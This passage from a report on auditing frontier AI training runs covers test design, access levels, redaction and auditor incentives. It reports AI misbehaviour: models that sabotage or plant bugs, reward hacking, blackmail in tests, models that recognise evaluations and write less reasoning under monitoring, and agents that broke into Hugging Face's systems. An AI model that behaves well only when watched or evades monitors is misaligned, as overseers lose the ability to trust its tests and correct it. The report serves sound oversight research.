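| An AI auditor, then a brief human review | Four Claude Sonnet 4 models trained on realistic reward hacks | Rated all four worse than their normal counterparts |
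| A person working with an AI auditor | Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic | Identified all three and cleared two harmless models |
| Anthropic's alignment audit | A model trained to put bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file | Missed it |

The successes are less reassuring than they look, because researchers worked hard to hide the fault in only one of the four exercises, the one in 2025. The human review of the Sonnet 4 models also found some worrying behaviour in the normal models. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them, but the finding suggests that false alarms could be a problem.

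The failure may be the most useful result for anyone designing an audit of a training run. Tests of the finished model revealed nothing, but Anthropic's training monitors flagged the data that caused the fault, and its monitoring of the model in use caught the harmful behaviour.

### What outside reviewers have published

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to Anthropic, METR and an internal team both accepted this level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Partly as a result, Anthropic changed its training to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which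 covered Opus 4.6, the reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report and found the evidence generally clear.

METR's May 2026 review of the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development was harsher. Anthropic had rated the risk very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. An auditor working during a training run won't have evidence from months of public use, so the developer's own evidence has to be much better.

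Redactions affect how much outsiders can learn from a review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic, by contrast, was heavily redacted. METR had about 11 weeks of access, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and saw data on training and compute as well as results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating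 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

Not every report gets an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

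### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model is only informative if it behaves in tests roughly as it would in real use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI, including auditing it before deployment, may become harder. By December the warning signs were stronger. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

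*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower but measures something narrower. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which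 direction.

The objection is a good one, because an auditor can't correct a test result without that estimate. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and then

observed rate of bad behaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests in which it suspects one)

Suppose a model's true rate of bad behaviour is 5%, and it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, the auditor sees bad behaviour in 2.85% of tests. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the auditor sees bad behaviour in only 0.2% of tests, and 100 tests would reveal none about 82% of the time. The real distortion is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

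Developers have partial remedies. Anthropic builds some tests from real internal transcripts, though it admits that its measures of test recognition are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Researchers with access to the weights can also suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real.

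Anthropic relies most on records of real internal use, which avoid the problem because they contain no tests. However, everyday work may rarely give a model the chance to do something seriously harmful.

### Whether access to the training process helps

An auditor who can't fully trust tests of the model might learn more from how the developer trained it. The argument for this has four premises:

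1. Training records don't change according to whether the finished model recognises a test.
2. A dangerous tendency leaves traces in those records.
3. The auditor can find the traces.
4. The auditor can tell from them how the model will behave in use.

The claim about the records is largely right, since reward code and training text are the same whoever reads them. The logged attempts are less dependable, because the model wrote them and may have behaved differently if it suspected someone was watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor, according to 凤凰网. The written reasoning may also leave out more as models improve. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

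The weakest premise is that a dangerous tendency leaves traces. Anthropic lists five ways a model could become misaligned, and expects only two to be detectable in the data from the later phases of training: rewarding the bad behaviour itself, and rewarding some other bad behaviour that then generalises. The other three are bad behaviour left over from pretraining, which is how Anthropic explains blackmail by its own models in tests; harmless-looking examples that together teach a bad lesson; and a model that deliberately produces innocent-looking data. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous forms of misalignment would currently leave signs, largely because its models are still poor at keeping secrets. But they are improving, and on one test of secretly completing a side task, the success rate when the model reasoned at length rose from about 0% to 3.8% with Mythos Preview.

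There is better evidence that auditors could find traces that do exist. Anthropic's monitors caught about 90% of the known reward hacks, and they flagged the training data of the planted model that Anthropic's audit had missed. That model may have been easier to catch in one respect, because its makers had deliberately trained it on bad examples, and a model that went wrong by accident might have none in its data.

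Predicting behaviour from the traces is also difficult. Anthropic saw reward hacking while training Mythos Preview and was somewhat concerned, but it couldn't tell how this would carry over to real use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced severe, pervasive misalignment without its knowledge, and "unlikely" once it takes its tests of the models into account. Even with full access, the developer draws a weaker conclusion from the training process alone than it does with test results.

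Access to the training process therefore helps, but only partly. Suppose that 60% of dangerous tendencies leave traces, that monitors find 90% of those, and that the auditor correctly interprets 70% of what they find. The auditor would then catch 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%, of dangerous tendencies from the records alone. If tests of the model catch half, and the two methods fail independently, together they would catch 69%. Only the 90% comes from an experiment, and assuming independence is optimistic, but the records would be worth adding even if the true figures were much worse. The records are also more useful for finding danger than for ruling it out. They can reveal a definite fault, such as a grader that rewards deleting tests, but clean records would not rule out three of Anthropic's five causes.

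### Compliance and adequacy

Developers publish safety frameworks that say which tests they will run and how they will respond to the results. A developer complies if it does what its framework says, and the framework is adequate if following it would keep the risk acceptably low. The standards that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply include the company's own policies and industry best practice. Checking a developer against its own policies tests compliance. Using industry best practice comes closer to testing adequacy, but it isn't enough if the whole industry is careless.

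A developer can follow its own rules and still leave risks unaddressed. Suppose its framework requires a halt if the model succeeds in 5 of 10 hacking attempts. The model succeeds in 4, and the run continues. The developer has complied, but the rule is poor because ten attempts are too few. Anthropic's security programme is a real example. It aims to protect the weights against most non-state attackers, but not against states with the most advanced hacking methods or insiders with continuing access to systems that handle the weights. The company could meet this standard in full and still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service.

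Compliance can be hard to judge too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading the policy and her colleagues' November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also disputes Anthropic's decision that it had not met one of its thresholds. Even a threshold of exactly double the earlier pace would leave room for argument, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

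A company can also change its framework. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An auditor checking compliance would use the version in force when the company made each decision. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the auditor would have to compare the versions, the newer of which may well be better, and ask why the company changed them.

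Judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate is harder than checking whether the developer followed it, because there is no general agreement on how much risk is acceptable and the law so far settles only part of the question. But if auditors checked only compliance, a developer could get a good report by writing a weak framework and following it. Auditors could report the two findings separately, for instance that the developer followed its framework but that the framework wouldn't have caught a particular danger.

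Developers sometimes supply evidence about whether their own safety practices are adequate. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. By November it had released Mythos 5.2. An auditor of the Mythos 5.2 training run could have started by asking which of the errors listed in April Anthropic had fixed.

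## What auditors may see and how much confidence follows

An auditor can check whether a developer has fixed its errors only if the developer gives access to the relevant records. Assurance is the confidence in a finding that the evidence justifies. Access sets an upper limit on assurance, because evidence that would look the same whether a claim were true or false is no reason to believe the claim.

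Suppose 90% of developers' statements about the size of a training run are true. An auditor who sees only the developer's own summary should stay 90% confident in a statement, because the summary would be just as convincing if the statement were false. If the auditor also gets the compute provider's records, suppose that checking them would expose 80% of false statements and never contradict a true one. When the auditor finds no contradiction, confidence rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. An auditor with only a day to read the same records might catch 30% of false statements, so finding no contradiction would raise confidence to only about 93%.

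Lack of time is a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

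### Kinds of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three depths of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture (the design of the network), the training data and the development documents. RUSI, a London security think tank, developed the framework with Google's support and consulted 39 experts. The framework covers private evaluators but not regulators or law enforcement.

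These depths of access suit tests of a model better than audits of a training run. An auditor can learn almost nothing from prompts about how many operations the run used, and can get the number of parameters from the weights but not the number of training tokens. With the token log and the scheduler's records, an auditor could estimate the operations well without access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues list items closer to what this auditor needs, including training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. They would match the amount of access to the scope of the audit and the assurance it is meant to provide.

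### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

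They recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so they want research funding and early pilots, starting with AAL-3. The higher levels also take longer. An auditor can read a file of documents in a few weeks, but ruling out deception about a run probably requires collecting evidence throughout the run.

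Suppose a developer that owns 100,000 chips claims that "this run used no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP". Its records describe only the pretraining from the larger example, which took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 chips over 46 days. The levels might apply to this claim as follows.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the developer | Evidence | Possible conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Its records are genuine and complete | Configuration file, token log, summary of chip use | The declared figures support the claim |
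| AAL-2 | It may be mistaken or selective, but doesn't forge records | Also scheduler records, bills, training code and interviews | The claim is probably true of the work found |
| AAL-3 | It may have hidden some work | Also recomputed samples and accounts for all its chips | The claim is true unless hidden work fits within the error in the accounts |
| AAL-4 | It may be trying to deceive the auditor | Also meters, network records and chip counts that it can't alter | The claim is true, apart from immaterial amounts |

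An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss a reinforcement learning phase that the developer left out of the file. In the larger example, that phase took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would bring the real total to 8.0 × 10^25 and make the claim false.

At AAL-2 the auditor would probably find that phase in the scheduler's records, unless it ran on a cluster the developer hadn't mentioned. But the claim leaves little margin, because the 30,000 chips would have reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 41.7% utilisation instead of the declared 40%, and a hardware count is rarely that precise. The auditor could more safely say that this work stayed below 10^26 FLOP, since exceeding that would have required 83% utilisation.

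Accounting for all the chips, as at AAL-3, would help the auditor find an unmentioned cluster. But with the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for, the developer could hide about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, and the true total could be 6.7 × 10^25. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need to reduce the error to about 0.6%. At AAL-4 the auditor would also need measurements that the developer can't falsify, and most of the equipment for that still exists only as prototypes and proposals.

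### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

A year earlier, outside assessors had far fewer rights. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything assessors discovered by using those models, as OpenAI's confidential information.

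Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the new arrangements. More of their terms appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Scope | Limits on access | Publication |
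| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight, over four months | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
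| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's protocols on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
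| Goodfire at OpenAI | Debugging and alignment during training runs | "Deep access", with few details | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This looks close to the access AAL-2 requires. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

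The ban on sharing architecture details could affect an audit of compute. If Anthropic considers the number of active parameters part of the architecture, METR can't calculate the number of operations from the model and would have to rely on the hardware count. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

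OpenAI gives its assessors some freedom within narrow limits. METR chooses its own priorities within the selected run, although OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a serious gap in an audit of a training run.

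Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that some of the reinforcement learning ran on a second cluster. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't get the cluster's logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

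Delaying publication is another way to limit a finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify when a run has already passed its declared size, since a 30-day delay would cover most of a 46-day run.

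### Whether the arrangements cover runs in progress

Anthropic's arrangement appears to cover training runs in progress. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions that govern how the company builds them. The exclusions for METR don't mention current runs. But the right to watch a run is weaker than the right to be notified of every large run before it starts.

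At OpenAI, only Goodfire's work clearly takes place during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards and reasoning from reinforcement learning, but only for the models and periods in its agreement. Transluce will read transcripts from earlier training runs. METR's project covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run "to date", so it would not cover a larger run that begins next month.

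METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic gives some idea of what an outsider can learn while training continues, although ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that this work was separate from the embedded programme. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, saw evidence about three recent unreleased models, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust because the data behind it are not public.

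### Why developers want secrecy

The developers' first argument is that auditors could leak trade secrets. The pretraining run in the larger example cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, so if an auditor leaked a method that halved the compute needed, a rival could save over $33 million on one such run. The leak could also make AI development faster and more dangerous, one of the reasons McCandlish gave for redacting METR's report. But an auditor may need the same information. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

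Theft is the second argument. Every laptop or password that a developer gives an outsider is another route for a thief. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks from outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities without stealing the weights
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
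- access that continues after the work has ended

These risks are more serious because the thief may be a foreign state and the stolen model may be useful as a weapon. An auditor with several large developers as clients would be an especially attractive target for spies.

These are good reasons to control access, but they apply more to some records than to others. Model weights need the strongest protection, and an auditor counting the operations used in training hardly needs to see them. Minutes recording who restarted a run after a bad test result may embarrass the company, but they would rarely help a rival train a model.

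### Ways to protect what auditors see

Hurel and colleagues divide safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. As in computer security, people should get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and both sides should plan as though someone has already broken in.

The simplest safeguard is an on-site room, where the auditor reads sensitive records on the developer's machines and takes away only notes that the developer has cleared. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, and OpenAI is supplying the devices for Transluce's staff. But the developer may be able to see which files the auditor opens. That matters if the auditor is choosing stretches of training to recompute, because sampling works only if the developer can't predict the choice. The auditor could avoid this problem by requiring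 the developer to commit to hashes of all its records before the auditor chooses any.

Giving fewer auditors access to information limits the number of people who could leak it. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. The METR team at Anthropic is siloed, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic but leaves fewer colleagues to catch the team's mistakes.

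Confidential computing could keep the auditor from seeing any of the records. The developer would load its logs into a protected chip running a program that both sides had approved, and the program would release only the answer. For the claim above, that could be a yes or no to whether the total exceeds 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The heavy overheads that researchers measured for training would hardly matter here, because adding up logs takes very little computing.

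The two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which the true figure might lie. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. The method also can't establish that the logs are genuine. It works much better for numbers than for judgements such as whether a grader rewarded deception, which usually require somebody to read the attempts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then have to trust its summary or analysis.

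### Two versions of a report

An auditor can also write a full report for a few readers and a redacted one for the public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because the committee can check the reasoning, the audit gives it more assurance than it gives a customer who sees only the conclusion.

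Auditors can publish unwelcome conclusions even when the developer has the right to redact their report. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. The reviewers, who had seen the private version of the August risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Anthropic didn't stop them from publishing this.

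The other piece was the heavily redacted report on the pace of research. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

A public report on the 5 × 10^25 claim could probably withstand redaction better than either. The auditor could leave out the number of parameters and tokens and the exact total, and still state that two independent counts came out below the limit, give the size of the error, and list the records that the developer had refused to show.

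## Who could carry out the audits

Readers of a redacted audit report can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to judge the auditor, and four tests can help them. A competent auditor can do the technical work. An independent auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news. An auditor with secure access can get the records even when the developer doesn't want to hand them over. An accountable auditor answers to someone who can inspect its work and punish a bad audit.

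No existing organisation passes all four tests on every question about a run. In the table below, the staff numbers for METR, Apollo and AISI are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department.

| Candidate | Questions it is best placed to answer | Present size and funding | Main conflict of interest |
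| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Whether the run was safe; with more engineers, whether it matched its declaration | METR 21 to 50 staff, Apollo 15 to 20; donations and payments from developers | They need developers' goodwill to see the next model |
| Accounting, certification and security firms | How much compute the run used; whether chip-hours are missing | The four largest accounting firms employ roughly 1.5 million people, few of them AI specialists; client fees | The client chooses and pays them, and may buy other services |
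| Government institutes | Whether the run was safe, especially regarding weapons and hacking; all four questions if a law gave them the records | AISI over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; CAISI far fewer staff; public money | Governments want their own AI companies to succeed, and use their models |
| Compute providers | How much compute the run used; whether other training took place on their chips | Very large companies; rental income | The developer is a major customer |
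| International inspectorate | Whether any country hid a large run | None exists | Inspectors may favour, or spy for, their own governments |

The nonprofits have the most experience of judging whether a developer handles its models safely, but their access to those models is not guaranteed. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that METR, Apollo and Transluce depend on whatever access they can negotiate. An evaluator that wants to see a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if it takes no money from the developer. Evaluators also have little accountability. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but evaluators can work without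 the forum's approval.

Commercial firms already check companies' security controls against established standards. Matching 9 million chip-days to logs and bills is fairly close to what accountants do when they check a warehouse's stock, but deciding whether a grader rewarded deception is unlike their usual work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large firms could bring in specialist evaluators as subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. A consulting firm that also helps clients install a developer's models would be a poor choice for the lead, because it benefits financially from that developer's good reputation.

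Government institutes can employ people with security clearances, and a law could give them access that no developer could withdraw. The institutes answer to ministers and legislatures, but governments rarely publish their assessments, so the public learns little. Brundage and colleagues single out AISI as the most open, though it also publishes only a limited amount.

Compute providers are better suited to giving evidence to another auditor than to carrying out audits themselves. A provider's billing records cover only its own chips, and a developer that owns its data centres has no provider. Some providers have also invested in AI developers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI.

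The closest existing body to an international inspectorate is a ten-member network that coordinates testing and includes the UK, the US, Japan and the European Commission. It has no power to inspect anyone, and China isn't a member. Brundage and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires "important data" to stay in the country unless the government approves its transfer, while the US restricts rival countries' access to AI technology. International inspectors would therefore need a treaty that overrode both countries' rules. Rival states might still prefer an international inspectorate to trusting each other's institutes.

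### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor can lose future work by honestly giving an unfavourable report. Suppose the contract is worth $1 million a year, the auditor hopes to keep it for five more years, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Such a report would cost the auditor $2.5 million in expected income. If an overseer re-checks one audit in five and always recognises a false report, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $12.5 million to make honesty the more profitable choice.

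If a lottery assigns auditors, an auditor loses no future work by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter dishonest reports. A ban on paying for favourable results doesn't protect the auditor's future work in this way. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would ban such payments and forbid a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. But the developer would still choose the auditor for its yearly compliance audit, and could choose a different one the next year.

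Auditors in other fields often limit how much they earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their annual fees. There are about five frontier developers, so an auditor that worked equally for all of them and for nobody else would earn 20% of its fees from each. To meet a 10% limit, it would have to earn half its fees elsewhere.

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that an auditor's business depends on its reputation, which a lenient report would ruin if it were found out later. This is reasonable when clients want credibility more than a pass, and the nonprofits' willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence for it. Evidence from the credit-rating industry is less encouraging. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the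 companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from audits of factory pollution in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. This happened under safeguards that seemed strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off cheats, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

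Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
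4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

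About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

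Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began. They also explain that the rules depend on each other, since re-measurement does little while a reputation for leniency still wins business, and a higher fee without checking just gives the auditor more money. Gujarat already had licensing and a limit on consecutive years, which many people would try first, and these had failed.

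The comparison with AI is weaker because Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year and hundreds of factories, so a lottery could mix them thoroughly. If only three auditors are competent to examine five developers, each developer soon knows all three. Learning how a developer trains its models also takes much longer than learning a factory's layout. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client.

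Accuracy bonuses are also hard to apply to judgments that can't be re-measured. A second team can check an auditor's work by recounting FLOP from the same logs or repeating a sample of training steps, but it can't measure whether an executive was right to resume a run after an alarming test. Two good auditors may disagree about that, and the bonus would reward whichever one guessed the checker's opinion.

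The Gujarat auditors visited each factory for about one day in each of three seasons, while embedded evaluators may spend months at a developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports two concerns about embedding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about evaluators who have a desk at the developer and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Random assignment and a central fund do not prevent evaluators from becoming friends with the staff.

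The largest difference from Gujarat may be that an AI evaluator often depends on the developer more for access than for money. A central fund would pay the evaluator regardless of its findings, but the developer could still make the next audit slow and unpleasant. The Gujarat remedy could work here only if evaluators also had a legal right to the developer's records.

### Enron and the auditor of auditors

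Financial auditing has a longer record of trying to fix such conflicts of interest. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen would have put both fees at risk by disputing the accounts. An AI evaluator that also helps a developer debug its models, as Goodfire does at OpenAI, would be in a similar position if it later audited the same models.

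Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services an auditor could sell to its clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The reform made false reports riskier for auditors, but they still had a reason to write them because companies went on choosing and paying their auditors.

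Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the meantime, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are. If the companies supplied most of that money, the assessors would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

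### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main difficulty with AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fees | The developer withholding payment after a bad report | The developer may still control access |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few qualified auditors, each with a lot to learn |
| Cooling-off periods | An auditor hoping for a job at the company it is examining | They shrink an already small workforce |
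| Licensing | Known incompetents or cheats continuing to work | Somebody has to detect the bad audits |
| Liability | Carelessness that hurts other people | One catastrophe could cost far more than an auditor owns |
| Auditor of auditors | Bad audits going unnoticed | It needs the same scarce experts |

Pooled fees look affordable. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The pretraining run in the larger example cost about $67 million, so a 1.5% levy on it would raise about $1 million, enough for an AAL-2 audit at the low end of the estimate. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment method, but want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. One alternative is for insurers to pay, since they lose money when an auditor understates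 a risk. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, and the worst harms from AI could far exceed it.

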